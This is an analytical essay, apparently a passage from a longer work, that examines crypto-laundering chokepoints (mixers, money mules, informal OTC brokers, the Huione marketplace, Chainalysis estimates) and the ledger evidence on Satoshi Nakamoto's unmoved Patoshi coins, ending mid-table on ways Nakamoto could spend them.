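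Blocks that contained Tornado Cash transactions paid 15% to 23% less in priority fees, the tips that users add to get a transaction processed sooner. Brownworth and colleagues infer that those who kept including these transactions did so on principle, not for money. But this compares whole blocks, which can differ in many other ways. A builder who left out one Tornado Cash payment would lose its fee and would not necessarily have a more profitable block.

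### Privacy and policing

One argument for mixers is that a public ledger reveals a lot about a person's finances, even to a friend who pays them back for dinner. The US Treasury's report recognises that people may want to conceal their wealth, business payments, donations or shopping habits, according to Digital Watch's *Crypto mixers gain recognition in US Treasury assessment*. Exposure can also put wealthy holders in physical danger, because a robber who finds them can force them to sign a transfer that no bank can reverse.

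The best reply is that an exchange already offers this sort of privacy, because the public trail ends there, and a court can still order it to hand over its records. That is enough for most people who trust both the exchange and the courts. It is much less useful to someone who supports a banned opposition party, or who worries that a hacker will steal the exchange's customer list.

Nicolas Roos, who led the office that prosecuted Samourai's founders, said mixers make it "virtually impossible for victims to recover their stolen funds." Honest users unintentionally add to the problem, because each deposit they make gives thieves a larger crowd to hide in. Sanctions can therefore make a mixer less useful even to criminals who ignore them, by driving honest users away.

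Defenders of mixers can answer that thieves still have to sell the coins. Exchanges can see that coins came from a mixer and can question or refuse them, without anyone banning a program that other people use lawfully. This is a good answer where exchanges are strict, but a mixer gives lax exchanges an excuse, because they can honestly say they saw no sign of a particular crime.

The two sides might agree on a mixer that offers less than complete secrecy. In 2024 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, and several colleagues proposed one in which users can prove when they withdraw that their deposit is not on a list of known criminal deposits, without revealing which deposit is theirs. Thieves would lose much of the cover that honest users give them. But somebody would have to maintain the list, and a thief who acted quickly could withdraw before the theft was on it. Nakamoto's coins would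 presumably pass such a test, since nobody alleges that they are stolen, but the exchange that received them would still ask for a passport.

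## Money mules and over-the-counter brokers

Exchanges and banks want to know who their customers are. Holders who won't or can't identify themselves, whether they are thieves, recluses or AI systems, can pay other people to help. A money mule lets someone else's money pass through their own account, which the bank opened after checking the mule's identity. A cash dealer supplies banknotes. Someone who knowingly buys stolen coins accepts the risk that the police will seize them. All of them want payment, and the holder has to trust them not to disappear with the money.

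### Why stolen passwords are cheap

The best argument that money mules are scarce comes from ordinary bank fraud. In *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) argue that thieves steal far more bank passwords than they can use, because they can't find enough mules.

The argument starts from Regulation E, a US rule that caps a customer's loss from an unauthorised online transfer at $50 if they report it quickly. If it were easy to send money out of an online account in a way that nobody could trace or reverse, dishonest customers could move their savings to a second account of their own, report a theft and collect a refund. Banks could not afford to offer refunds if this worked, so such transfers must be hard to make, even for a thief with a stolen password.

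Mules get around it. *Phishing and Money Mules*, a 2010 paper by the same two researchers, gives an example. A thief sends $100 from a victim's account to a mule, who keeps $10 and forwards $90 by a method that can't be reversed. When the victim complains, the bank refunds the $100 and takes it back from the mule. The victim has lost nothing and the mule is $90 poorer, so the thief has really stolen from the mule. If the mule can't repay, a bank bears the loss. Many mules believe they have a genuine job working from home, and most handle only one transfer.

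Prices support the idea that mules are scarce. Sellers asked for at most about 5% of an account's balance for its password. If the password to a $1,000 account costs $50, nearly all the value goes to whoever can empty the account, which suggests that emptying it is the hard part. Passwords were plentiful, with one network of infected computers collecting them at a rate of about 300,000 a year. Using them all would have taken roughly as many mules. Florêncio and Herley infer that making mules harder to recruit would reduce fraud, while making passwords harder to steal might not.

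The argument's weak point is its price data, which came from asking prices in chat rooms. Florêncio and Herley knew of no published account of a completed sale. In earlier work, they had explained the low prices differently, saying that so many sellers were cheats that buyers would not pay much for anything. Both explanations could be true. They claim only that their argument holds for the bank accounts of American consumers.

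### Whether coins need mules too

Part of the argument fails for cryptocurrency. Bitcoin payments are hard to reverse after an hour, and no rule obliges anyone to refund the victim, so a thief who has the coins doesn't need a mule to make the transfer final. The thief does need a name that an exchange or bank will accept. Once the money reaches a named account, the exchange can freeze the account and the bank may be able to return the payment.

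The mule still bears much of that risk. In a January 2026 study that Asia Times republished, Chainalysis described how recruiters advertise for people to rent out their bank or exchange accounts, and warn them that they will bear all losses and legal consequences if the authorities step in. Unlike many of the mules in the bank frauds, these people are unlikely to believe the job is honest.

*Detection of Crowdsourcing Cryptocurrency Laundering via Multi-Task Collaboration* (Li, Zhou and Sun, 2025) describes how recruiters organise money mules into pyramids, with several levels of agents who earn bonuses and ordinary people at the bottom who move the money. Those people pass an exchange's identity check because their documents are real. Their transactions also vary widely, which makes them harder to recognise than those of a hacker who runs every account alone. The researchers' detection program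 looks for groups of connected transactions as well as suspicious individual ones, and it beat earlier methods by an average of 53.4% on this kind of laundering.

Judging by prices, helpers are much less scarce for stolen coins than for stolen bank passwords. Chainalysis found dealers offering openly criminal coins at a discount that was sometimes 10–20%, so the buyer gets at most a fifth of the value for taking on the remaining work and risk. For bank passwords, the discount was 95% or more. The comparison is rough, because a password offers only a chance at money that the bank may take back, while a thief already controls the coins. Still, stolen coins should sell for much less if willing buyers were as scarce as mules seem to have been in 2011.

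### Licensed and informal brokers

A licensed over-the-counter desk, such as Galaxy Digital's, checks who the client is and where the coins came from. Informal brokers charge customers extra to skip the identity check.

Many informal desks advertise "White U", supposedly clean USDT, Tether's dollar token. They often charge more than the market price for it, and Chainalysis interprets the difference as a premium for avoiding regulation, especially China's limits on moving money abroad. The coins are often less clean than advertised. Blockchain records show the same desks trading regularly with known launderers.

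Tom Keatinge of RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, told Chainalysis that these limits explain why the networks grew so fast. Rich people in China want to move money out of the country, and criminal groups in the West want to launder money. A broker can match their needs, and the wealthy customers provide a large pool of money to draw on. If Keatinge is right, the networks' capacity may depend less on how many mules they can recruit than on how much money people want to get out of China. Tighter limits would then also help American drug dealers, as long as people could still get around them.

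### What Chainalysis counted

Chainalysis estimates that launderers received at least $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, up from $10 billion in 2020. Chinese-language networks handled $16.1 billion of it, about $44 million a day, through 1,799 active wallets. Chainalysis sorts these networks' services into six types and measures how long each took to receive its first $1 billion.

| Service | What it supplies | Days to the first $1 billion |
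|---|---|---|
| "Black U" dealers | A market for openly criminal coins | 236 |
| "Running points" brokers | Other people's bank and exchange accounts | 843 |
| Informal OTC desks | Trades without an identity check | 1,136 |
| Teams of money mules | People and accounts that move money, and cash | 1,277 |
| Money movement services | Mixing and swaps between coins | 1,790 |
| Gambling services | A plausible explanation for sudden wealth | Not yet reached |

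The study reports that money flowing to these networks has grown 7,325 times faster since 2020 than money flowing to exchanges. That figure is less impressive than it looks because the networks started from almost nothing. The table measures time from the first payment to any address Chainalysis has identified, so the times would be too short if earlier payments went to addresses it missed.

The company finds these services largely through their advertisements on Telegram, a messaging app, and counts the money that reaches wallets it has attributed to them. It discloses little about how it makes those attributions. A spokesperson declined to give details and pointed to the company's website, which mentions machine learning and forensic experts (Howcroft, 2026, *Criminals used crypto to launder $82 billion in dirty money, report finds*).

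Chainalysis calls its totals a lower bound because it can't count wallets it hasn't found, and it has since raised some of them. *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) raised the company's estimate of everything criminals received in 2023 from $24.2 billion to $46.1 billion. Torpey reports in *Illicit Crypto Flows Climbed to $154 Billion in 2025* that the 2024 figure later rose from $40.9 billion to $57.2 billion. Analysts have had five more years to find wallets used in 2020 than those used in 2025, so late discoveries probably don't explain the rise in laundering between those years.

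But the totals could also be too high. If a running-points broker passes money to a mule team, the same dollar would count twice unless Chainalysis removes such repeats. Informal desks also serve people who are evading China's currency controls with money they earned honestly. These customers may be breaking Chinese law, but they are not laundering the proceeds of fraud.

Other companies get very different numbers. TRM Labs' *2026 Crypto Crime Report* (2026) puts the volume of Chinese-language escrow services and underground banks at more than $103 billion in 2025, which is larger than Chainalysis's total for all laundering worldwide. Much of the difference is probably due to definitions. TRM Labs counts escrow services, while Chainalysis excludes them on the grounds that they don't control the laundering. It seems safe to say that the networks handle tens of billions of dollars a year, but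 not to give a more precise figure.

### The discount as a price

A dealer's discount puts a price on the chokepoint. Suppose a buyer pays 1 − d for coins with a market value of 1, where d is the discount. Let p be the chance that the buyer loses the coins to a freeze or seizure, and let c cover the buyer's other costs, profit and reward for risking prison. If competition leaves no further profit, the buyer pays what the coins are worth after these deductions:

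1 − d = 1 − p − c, so d = p + c

Buyers who accept a discount of 10–20% presumably have other costs, so they must expect to lose a smaller share of their coins than the discount. With a discount of 15% and other costs of 5%, for example, they would expect to lose one purchase in ten. Their expectations could be wrong, but buyers who are badly wrong will soon go out of business.

The discount directly reduces net purchasing power. A criminal selling 100 bitcoin, worth $4.5 million, would lose between $450,000 and $900,000, while a customer with identity documents who pays an exchange 0.5% would lose $22,500.

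Some of the discount may be unrelated to the checks. Buyers may fear being cheated, as in the market for stolen passwords, and a thief in a hurry will accept less. The discount also reflects the coins' origin, not just the seller's anonymity. An anonymous holder of plainly clean coins might get a much better price, since some buyers pay extra for them.

Changes in the discount would reveal more than its level, provided that somebody also measured how much money was being laundered.

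| Discount | Amount laundered | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Falls | Intermediaries are scarcer or more afraid, so the checks have tightened |
| Rises | Rises | Criminals have more coins to sell |
| Falls | Rises | Intermediaries are more plentiful or less afraid, so the checks have weakened |
| Falls | Falls | Criminals have fewer coins to sell, or other ways to spend them |

The discount therefore doesn't always rise because enforcement has improved or fall because enforcement has weakened. A huge theft could push the discount up for months without any change in enforcement.

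According to Chainalysis, the amount laundered has risen about eightfold since 2020. This could mean that laundering has become easier, or that fraud and theft have produced more money to launder. A few years of consistent data on the discount would help more in choosing between these explanations than another estimate of the total, but the Chainalysis study gives the discount for only one point in time.

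### The action against Huione Group

Holders who use informal brokers can easily be robbed, as Zhimin Qian and Jian Wen apparently were in 2018. "Guarantee" marketplaces reduce this risk by holding a customer's payment until the job is done and publishing seller ratings, much as shopping websites do.

The largest belonged to Huione Group, a Cambodian conglomerate that also owned a payments company and a cryptocurrency exchange. FinCEN's *Imposition of Special Measure Regarding Huione Group as a Foreign Financial Institution* (2025) found that the group had received at least $4 billion in criminal proceeds between August 2021 and January 2025, including $37.6 million from North Korean thefts. It also found that several officials at the payments company had personal relationships with a North Korean who had close ties to his country's main foreign intelligence agency, and that the company's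 senior leaders knew of his North Korean links.

The finding relies partly on secret information. The thefts and scams itemised in the published rule total only about $340 million, so outsiders can't check most of the $4 billion. But the group itself admitted in July 2024 that its ability to check customers' identities was "seriously insufficient". That same month, a stablecoin issuer froze more than $29 million in one of the group's wallets. In September, Huione launched its own dollar token, which it advertised as "unfreezable".

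The US rule, which FinCEN proposed in May 2025 and issued in October, bars American financial institutions from keeping correspondent accounts for Huione. Foreign banks use such accounts to make and receive dollar payments. Huione had no known offices in the US, so the rule works mostly through foreign banks, which must keep Huione's money out of their own American accounts.

By October, Cambodia's central bank and Telegram had already done much of the damage to Huione. The bank had withdrawn the payments company's licence in March, and Telegram had banned the marketplace soon after FinCEN's proposal. Huione sent its sellers to a rival, Tudou Guarantee, in which it had bought a 30% stake five months earlier, according to American Banker's *$12 billion crypto scam market Tudou shuts down*. Flare's *The Tudou Succession* reports that Tudou's activity rose roughly seventyfold and that more than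 30 successor markets were competing for Huione's sellers within weeks. Another large marketplace, Xinbi Guarantee, lost its Telegram channels on the same day as Huione but rebuilt them within days.

Tudou closed in early 2026, which RUSI attributes to pressure from the Chinese police. RUSI also reports that Huione's chairman, Li Xiong, was extradited to China in April. Xinbi then became the leading marketplace, until the US sanctioned it in September and obtained a warrant to seize its Telegram channels. *US disrupts Xinbi Guarantee marketplace fueling the cyber scam economy* (Reddick, 2026) reports that the government also took $52.8 million from 52 wallets. That is about 0.2% of the $24 billion Xinbi had processed since 2022, though a marketplace holds only a small part of its turnover at any time.

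Sellers of laundering services can move easily because they don't depend on any one marketplace. Recorded Future's *Tajin Group* (2026) examines a seller that advertised on two at once. When a marketplace closes, sellers lose a place to advertise and a source of trust, but they keep their accounts, their mules and many of their customers.

Huione's payments company also came back under another name. According to FinCEN's *Definition of Huione Group, a Financial Institution Operating Outside the United States* (2026), a company called H-Pay took over its branches, and new signs had replaced the old ones by November 2025. A journalist who called the old hotline was told to use H-Pay's app. In June 2026 FinCEN proposed extending its rule to H-Pay and to any "successor entity", so that the company could not avoid the rule by changing its name again.

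The move caused problems for customers. In December 2025 H-Pay suffered a bank run, and depositors learned of a "Huione Deferred Payment Plan" from a note in Chinese on the door of its headquarters. They had to wait for their money. Some had presumably chosen Huione because it asked few questions, and those with criminal proceeds could not easily complain to a regulator.

### How much the networks could absorb after Bybit

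In February 2025 hackers stole about $1.46 billion, nearly all of it in ether or closely related tokens, from Bybit, a large exchange based in Dubai. TRM Labs calculates that this was 51% of the cryptocurrency hackers stole that year. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea within days.

The thieves exchanged most of the ether for bitcoin in less than two weeks. In April Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, reported that investigators could still trace 68.6% of the stolen money and had lost track of 27.6%. Authorities and companies had frozen only the remaining 3.8%, roughly $55 million, even though the whole industry was watching for the coins.

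A thief who swaps ether for bitcoin still has to sell the bitcoin, so the two weeks measure only how long the swaps took, not how long it takes to turn stolen money into dollars or yuan. Chainalysis's finding that Black U dealers cleared very large transfers in an average of 1.6 minutes in late 2025 has the same limitation. That is too fast for most freezes, but the buyer may hold the coins for months.

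At $44 million a day, the Chinese-language networks that Chainalysis identified would need roughly 33 days to handle $1.46 billion if they did nothing else. Using TRM Labs' broader total, the estimate falls to about five days. The networks already had other customers, so the real time would be longer unless they could expand quickly.

An earlier theft shows that at least some North Korean money takes this route. In May 2024 hackers stole about $308 million from DMM, a Japanese exchange. FinCEN traced $35 million of it, about 11%, to Huione in July. Huione accepted the money even though the theft was already widely known. FinCEN could see little of what happened next, but it thinks North Korea probably used Huione to obtain ordinary currency.

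### Two ways to read the totals

The pessimistic reading is that the chokepoint has failed. Laundering has grown to at least $82 billion a year, and new marketplaces replace closed ones within weeks. A discount of 10–20% will not deter a thief who paid nothing for the coins, since someone who stole $10 million would still keep at least $8 million.

The other reading is that the checks make laundering more expensive and riskier. Ordinary customers pay an exchange a small fee, while criminals who use these dealers pay many times as much and have to trust strangers who may rob them. Chainalysis reports that the Chinese-language networks now launder more than 10% of the money from "pig butchering", in which a fraudster befriends victims and persuades them to invest in something fake. The fraudsters' use of exchanges has steadily declined over the same period, and Chainalysis suggests that this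 may be because exchanges can freeze money.

That evidence for the toll is real but limited. If the networks handle a little over a tenth of this money, most of it still goes elsewhere. Exchanges remain a common destination for scam money on Tron. Running-points brokers also send money to accounts at large exchanges, probably in mules' names, so some of the money that appears to bypass exchanges still reaches them.

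For thefts and frauds of ordinary size, the pessimistic reading seems closer to the truth, because laundering costs little enough to leave crime profitable. That reading fits large fortunes less well. An owner of 80,000 bitcoin, worth $3.6 billion, would need the entire capacity of the networks in Chainalysis's study for 82 days. An owner of a million bitcoin would need it for almost three years and would lose nearly $7 billion to a 15% discount. The owner would also need many brokers and mules, any of whom could steal the coins they were handling or report the owner to the police.

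## How many coins Satoshi Nakamoto has, and which have moved

The best-known owner of a fortune that size is Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's unidentified designer. Jameson Lopp, in *Was Satoshi a Greedy Miner?*, dates Nakamoto's last post on the main Bitcoin forum to 13 December 2010 and the last message anyone received to 26 April 2011. Every figure for Nakamoto's holding is inferred from the ledger.

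The usual tracing methods hardly help with these coins. Each mining reward, then 50 bitcoin per block, went to a new address, and the common-input rule can't group these addresses because the owner has spent almost nothing. Researchers have instead grouped the blocks by traces left by the mining.

### Two counters in the early blocks

The nonce, the number that miners keep changing until they find a valid block, has 2^32 possible values, or about 4.3 billion. In 2009 a block took about that many attempts on average, so a miner could try every nonce and still fail. Nakamoto's software then added one to a second number, the extranonce, which changed the block's contents and gave the miner another 4.3 billion hashes to try.

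The software didn't reset the extranonce after each block, so it kept rising until someone restarted the program. Each block permanently recorded its current value. The researcher Sergio Demian Lerner realised that this value showed roughly how long a miner's program had been running. For *The Well Deserved Fortune of Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin creator, Visionary and Genius* (Lerner, 2013), he plotted a dot for each of the first 36,288 blocks, with the block's number along the bottom and its extranonce up the side.

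Most miners left shallow lines on this plot. The software added one to a miner's extranonce whenever the computer ran out of nonces or somebody found a block. Most computers rarely ran out before the next block, so their extranonce rose by about one per block. One miner's lines were much steeper, rising by about four per block until August 2009. These lines almost never overlapped, and they dropped back to zero roughly every 100 hours, perhaps because the owner restarted the program after backing up the wallet. Lerner calls this miner "Patoshi", a name that leaves open whether it was Satoshi.

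Later in 2013 he found a second mark. The last byte of a nonce can be anything from 0 to 255, but in Patoshi's blocks it was always between 0 and 9 or between 19 and 58. Those 50 values are about a fifth of the total, which explains the steep lines, since a program that tries only a fifth of the nonces runs out of them about five times as fast.

In Bitslog's *The Return of the Deniers and the Revenge of Patoshi* (2019), a post on his blog, Lerner uses these bands to count Patoshi's blocks without looking at the lines. About 27,680 of the first 50,000 blocks had a nonce in the bands. Other miners' nonces would land there by chance about one time in five, so if Q is the number of Patoshi's blocks,

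Q + (50,000 − Q) / 5 ≈ 27,680, which gives Q ≈ 22,100.

At 50 bitcoin each, the roughly 22,000 blocks come to about 1.1 million bitcoin. Following the lines gives about the same number of blocks, and the agreement between two separate clues is strong evidence that the pattern is real. The bands alone can't show which blocks are Patoshi's, because nearly 5,600 other blocks fall in them by chance.

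### One machine or several

A developer who writes as nullc has argued that several parties mined the million coins and that the lines account for more like 200,000. The spending record makes this hard to believe. By Lerner's count, 99.9% of Patoshi's blocks are unspent, compared with 10% of the other early blocks, and separate miners are unlikely to have all kept their coins.

Lerner also looked at the timestamps that miners' computers put on their blocks. Computer clocks disagree, so a block sometimes has an earlier timestamp than the one before it. This happened 694 times in the first 50,000 blocks but never between two of Patoshi's, and Lerner concludes that Patoshi used a single clock. Lopp found that Patoshi hardly ever mined two blocks in a row less than five minutes apart, probably because the program paused after each success. With gaps that long, two clocks that differed by a minute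 would not have put the timestamps out of order either, which makes Lerner's evidence less decisive. But the miner paused only after its own blocks, and separate machines would have had to coordinate to do that.

In *The Patoshi Mining Machine* (Bitslog, 2020), Lerner searched early blocks for other nonces that would have solved them. A miner who counts upwards and stops at the first solution should usually record the lowest one. Ordinary miners did so in 94% of the cases he found. Patoshi's nonces fell into five bands of equal width, and within each band the recorded solution was the highest in 94% to 97% of cases. So Patoshi was apparently counting down through five bands at once, with software that nobody else had. A single good computer from 2009 could have done all of this.

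An apparent mistake also suggests that the owner used one computer. For four days in January 2009, two of the steep lines ran side by side, as if the owner had accidentally started the program twice. Lopp calculates that the combined speed was only 28% higher than usual. A second computer would have doubled the speed, but two copies running on one computer have to share its processor.

### From the machine to Nakamoto

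The pattern identifies a machine, but only circumstantial evidence links that machine to Nakamoto. The pattern begins with the first blocks, when hardly anyone else knew the network existed, and two payments that Nakamoto made came from blocks in the pattern. On 12 January 2009, in the network's first payment, Nakamoto sent the programmer Hal Finney coins from the reward for block 9. Finney remembered getting ten bitcoin as a test. That April another developer, Mike Hearn, sent Nakamoto 32.51 bitcoin and got them back with 50 more, which came from the reward for block 5,326. *Cooperation among an anonymous group protected Bitcoin during failures of decentralization* (Blackburn, Huber and colleagues, 2022) identified this payment from emails that Hearn published in 2017.

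Those emails are not digitally signed, so Lerner says the link can never be certain. BitMEX Research's *Satoshi's 1 Million Bitcoin* notes that block 9 is on a line of just 11 blocks, too short to prove much. Blockworks' *Why Satoshi might still hold the keys to $123B BTC* adds that somebody else could have written a better miner, since the code was public and only about 9,000 lines long. But that person would have needed the miner almost from the first day, and researchers would have had to wrongly assign both of the blocks Nakamoto paid from. Nakamoto therefore very probably ran the machine, but this does not show who Nakamoto is or whether anyone still has the keys.

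### Why the estimates differ by half a million coins

Whale Alert, a service that tracks large transactions, published the highest single figure before 2026, according to CoinDesk's *Whale Alert Identifies 1.125 Million BTC as Satoshi's Stash*. The newest estimate is in *How much bitcoin does Satoshi own, and has any of it moved?* (2026) by Bitquery, a company that indexes blockchains.

| Estimate | Year | Bitcoin mined | How |
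|---|---|---|---|
| Lerner | 2013 | About 1 million | Lines, judged by eye |
| BitMEX Research | 2018 | 600,000–700,000 | Lines, with little weight on those after August 2009 |
| Lerner | 2019 | About 1.1 million | Lines, followed by a program, and nonce bands |
| Whale Alert | 2020 | 1,125,150 | Lines and more specific nonce patterns |
| Blackburn and colleagues | 2022 | 1,108,550 | Steep lines, leaving out ambiguous blocks |
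| Lopp | 2022 | About 1.1 million | Lerner's blocks, with an assumed error below 1% |
| Bitquery | 2026 | 890,000–1,170,000 | Lines and nonce bands, at several levels of strictness |

BitMEX Research is the outlier. It assigned 740,750 bitcoin to the dominant miner up to August 2009 and another 227,650 after that. It considered the later blocks weak evidence, because the lines had gaps and rose by anything from 1.1 to 10 per block. It then settled on a rounder, lower figure to allow for its own errors. (Many websites that track Nakamoto's wealth use about 970,000, which is almost exactly the total that BitMEX Research considered too high.)

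Two other choices lowered its figure. It stopped at block 36,288, roughly the end of 2009, while most of the others continued to May 2010. The missing months may explain the gap of about 130,000 bitcoin between its full count and Lerner's 1.1 million. It also didn't use the nonce bands, which Lerner considers the best clue.

A single miner could have produced the messy later lines. Lerner found that the machine stopped trying parts of its nonce range after about block 18,000, and Lopp shows its speed falling in steps. More people were also joining, which changed how far the extranonce rose between blocks. A figure near 1.1 million therefore seems more likely than one near 650,000. But as more people mined, more of their blocks would also have matched the pattern by chance, so the count for these months is still the least reliable part of every estimate.

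Blackburn and colleagues report that their method is more than 99% accurate. They tested it on addresses whose owners had identified themselves, mostly on internet forums. It correctly classified 2,978 of 2,982 pairs with the same owner and 13,221 of 13,308 pairs with different owners. Nakamoto publicly identified hardly any addresses, so this is a good test of the method on other early miners but provides little evidence about Nakamoto's own total.

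### The Bitquery audit

Bitquery rebuilt the pattern from the raw data of all 54,316 blocks up to the last one that researchers usually attribute to the machine, without starting from an existing list. It chose its thresholds using 19 blocks that earlier studies agreed were Patoshi's and two that they agreed were not. It graded each block it selected as high, medium or low confidence, and it published a fingerprint of the finished file before comparing the results with the public list of 21,953 blocks.

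Bitquery found only 15,803 blocks with the settings it had written down in advance. After several changes, it found 23,466, nearly 50% more. It disclosed each change, including one that added about a sixth of the final total. The blocks it graded high agree with the public list 99.2% of the time, and 99.5% of the coins from them have never moved. Only 71% of the coins from blocks graded low have never moved, which suggests that many of those blocks belonged to other people.

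The audit's checks confirm that. When Bitquery applied the same rules to later blocks, where the machine should no longer appear, the rules still selected about 4,300 blocks. At that rate, chance would account for all of the roughly 3,500 blocks that Bitquery selected but that aren't on the public list.

This makes little difference to how many coins are left, because the owners of most of those doubtful blocks spent the coins long ago. Bitquery compared every reward with every payment in Bitcoin's history up to 1 September 2026 and found that 1,023,352 of the coins it had selected had never moved. Only 28,200 of those come from the doubtful blocks, and the other 995,152 come from blocks on both lists. The public list alone gives a slightly higher figure, 1,096,102.

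The 1,023,352 bitcoin, worth about $46 billion at $45,000 each, were worth $79 billion on 1 September, when the price was $77,582.

### The coins that left

Only 31 rewards on the public list have ever moved, a total of 1,550 bitcoin.

| When they moved | Rewards | Bitcoin |
|---|---|---|
| January–April 2009 | 6 | 300 |
| April 2010 | 1 | 50 |
| 17 May 2010 | 11 | 550 |
| July 2010 | 2 | 100 |
| 2011–2017 | 11 | 550 |

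The first group includes the payments to Finney and Hearn. The largest movement came on 17 May 2010, two weeks after the machine mined its last known block. Someone spent twelve rewards that night, including one missing from the public list. One transaction sent 500 bitcoin to an address that had also received other miners' rewards. The money left that address the next evening. An hour after the first transaction, a second sent 100 bitcoin to a new address. The ledger doesn't show whether these were payments to other people or transfers between the owner's wallets.

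Blackburn and colleagues note that the ten rewards in the first transaction came from ten different lines. The common-input rule implies that one owner had the keys to blocks from ten separate runs of the program, which supports the single-miner theory independently of the mining traces. A bitcoin then cost less than a cent, so all 600 would have sold for less than $6, compared with $27 million today.

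Bitquery thinks most of the eleven rewards that moved after 2010 belonged to other early miners, because ten of them are from the part of the list with the weakest evidence. The exception is the reward for block 2,577, for which Bitquery grades the evidence as high. It moved on 2 June 2011, five weeks after Nakamoto's last known message. If it was Nakamoto's, somebody was still using at least one of Nakamoto's keys then. Whale Alert confidently attributed only 19 spent rewards to Patoshi, and its method would probably have excluded this one. Nothing on the public list has moved since December 2017.

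### Early coins that moved after 2020

From 2020 to September 2026, 28 other rewards from the same early period moved, and many of them set off speculation that Nakamoto was back. None met all three conditions Bitquery had set in advance for attributing such a coin to Nakamoto: a high grade, a place on at least one independent list and outside confirmation of the payment.

That result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Bitquery gives a high grade only to blocks below number 20,000, so 22 of the 28 could never have qualified. The better evidence is that 25 of the 28 are missing even from Bitquery's broadest selection, which includes thousands of blocks that are probably not Patoshi's.

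The remaining three are borderline. Two moved in April 2022 and have the lowest grade. The third, from block 2,455, has a medium grade and was one of five rewards that moved within 45 minutes on 20 September 2024. Lopp said the same day that none of the five fitted the pattern, and Bitquery agrees about the other four. The five moved one after another, so they probably had one owner, and block 2,455 is most likely a false match.

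Deccan Chronicle's *Old Bitcoin Wallets Move $1.2 Billion, Rattling Crypto Market* (2026) reported that nearly 28,000 other bitcoin, idle for at least seven years, moved in early December, too late for the audit to include. The audit also can't rule out that Nakamoto owns coins outside the pattern. Lopp points out that Nakamoto may have kept mining after May 2010 with the public software, and those blocks would look like anyone else's.

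## Why Satoshi's coins have stayed where they are

On 17 May 2010 somebody, very probably Nakamoto, transferred 600 bitcoin, so at least some of the machine's keys still worked then. The remaining million or so coins were worth at most about $10,000 at the time. They were worth about $118 billion in July 2025, with bitcoin near $115,000, and about $46 billion in early December 2026. No coins in the pattern have moved since the summer of 2010, apart from a few rewards that mostly seem to have belonged to other miners.

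Either nobody can sign transactions for the coins any more, or a living owner is choosing not to move them. Both kinds of explanation make predictions, but several explanations make much the same ones.

### If nobody can sign

Nakamoto's death could explain why the messages stopped and the coins haven't moved, but the departure looked deliberate. In April 2011 Nakamoto emailed the developer Mike Hearn about having "moved on to other things". A later death is possible, though not especially likely for someone young. About one in twenty American men who were 35 in 2011 had died by 2026. The keys would also have to be out of reach, because an heir who found the wallet could have sold the coins.

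If Nakamoto lost the keys, the coins will never move at any price. A loss before May 2010 seems unlikely, since that night's largest payment used keys from ten separate runs of the mining program. But the payment could only have used keys that still existed, so it doesn't prove that the other 20,000 or so had survived. A loss soon afterwards is easy to imagine, because people don't take great care of a file worth a few thousand dollars and Nakamoto was about to leave the project.

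Deliberate destruction of the keys would also explain why the coins haven't moved. Nakamoto wrote on the Bitcoin forum in June 2010 that lost coins make everyone else's slightly more valuable, and compared them to a donation. Nakamoto could have reassured other holders by sending the coins to an address for which nobody can have a key, a transfer anyone could have checked, but never did. Deleting the wallet would have left no trace on the ledger, so it would look the same there as an accidental loss.

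The coins' long inactivity doesn't prove that the keys are gone, since Galaxy's client left 80,000 bitcoin alone for 14 years and then sold them. On the other hand, Lerner found that owners had spent the coins from about 90% of the other early blocks. How strongly the inactivity suggests lost keys depends on what sort of person the living owner would be. Suppose it is equally likely at the start that someone has the keys and that nobody does, and that an owner with the keys would have a fixed chance each year of moving at least one coin.

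| Chance of a move in any one year | Chance of 16 silent years | Resulting chance that someone has the keys |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3% | 3% |
| 10% | 19% | 16% |
| 2% | 72% | 42% |

These yearly chances are invented. The coins' inactivity nearly rules out an owner who sells a little now and then, but is only weak evidence against one who decided long ago never to touch them.

### Why a living owner might wait

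Nakamoto may be leaving the coins unspent for Bitcoin's sake. Nakamoto's mining machine paused after each of its own blocks and slowed down in steps as other people joined, which would make sense if the aim was to keep the network running without taking every reward. Someone with that aim might not regard the coins as theirs to spend. This fits the record well but doesn't explain why Nakamoto neither destroyed the coins in public nor used them to pay for Bitcoin's development.

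Fear of being identified would keep an owner away from exchanges and from sellers who need a delivery address. It is a weaker explanation for the early years, because outsiders had no good way to pick out these rewards until Lerner published the pattern in 2013. The US Treasury also didn't say until that year that exchanges had the duties of money transmitters. An owner who sold 10,000 coins in 2012, at about $10 each, would have raised $100,000 and probably attracted little notice. Still, Nakamoto had warned in 2008 that payments could reveal a common owner, and may have been cautious from the start.

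Fear of crashing the price gained support as an explanation on 5 December 2026, when a rumour spread that Nakamoto had moved one reward of 50 bitcoin, worth about $2.2 million. 채 (2026), in *블록 30,178 논란…카이로스 리서치 ‘패토시 집합에 없다’, 아캄 라벨 흔들렸다*, reports that bitcoin fell on Binance from about $44,700 to $42,000, or 6%, before recovering completely. Such a fall takes about $2.8 billion off the paper value of Nakamoto's coins. Traders were already selling heavily for other reasons, so the rumour may have caused only part of the drop. Still, an owner who cared about the price would have good reason not to move even one reward. Fear of crashing the price, like fear of being identified, explains the years before 2013 poorly.

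Tax is a weak explanation because it takes only a share of the gain, so an owner who wants money is still better off selling some coins than none. At a rate of 25%, Nakamoto would have to sell about $13.3 million worth to keep $10 million. Legal trouble is harder to assess. If Nakamoto were identified, people would sue, and an official might argue that releasing Bitcoin broke a law. But no authority is publicly known to have accused Nakamoto of a crime. Neither danger would stop an owner from moving coins between their own addresses, and tax offices generally don't treat such transfers as sales.

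Finally, Nakamoto may not need the money. This is nearly impossible to test, because the coins would stay unmoved whether their owner had no use for them or had died. Rich people often give money away, and these coins have never funded a donation, but Nakamoto could be donating other money.

Several of these explanations could be true together. For example, a comfortable person who disliked attention might have deleted the wallet in 2011 and never regretted it. The simplest explanation for the whole record is that nobody can sign transactions with Satoshi's keys. If somebody can, a decision never to spend the coins fits better than fear of taxes or identity checks, because someone with those fears could still have made at least a few early sales.

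### Ten million dollars' worth of goods

If Nakamoto is alive, has the keys and wants to buy $10 million worth of goods, five of the original 50-bitcoin block rewards would more than cover it at $45,000 per bitcoin.

| Route | Rewards moved | What the other party learns | What anyone can see on the ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange | 5 | Legal name, bank account and which early coins the customer has | Coins going to the exchange |
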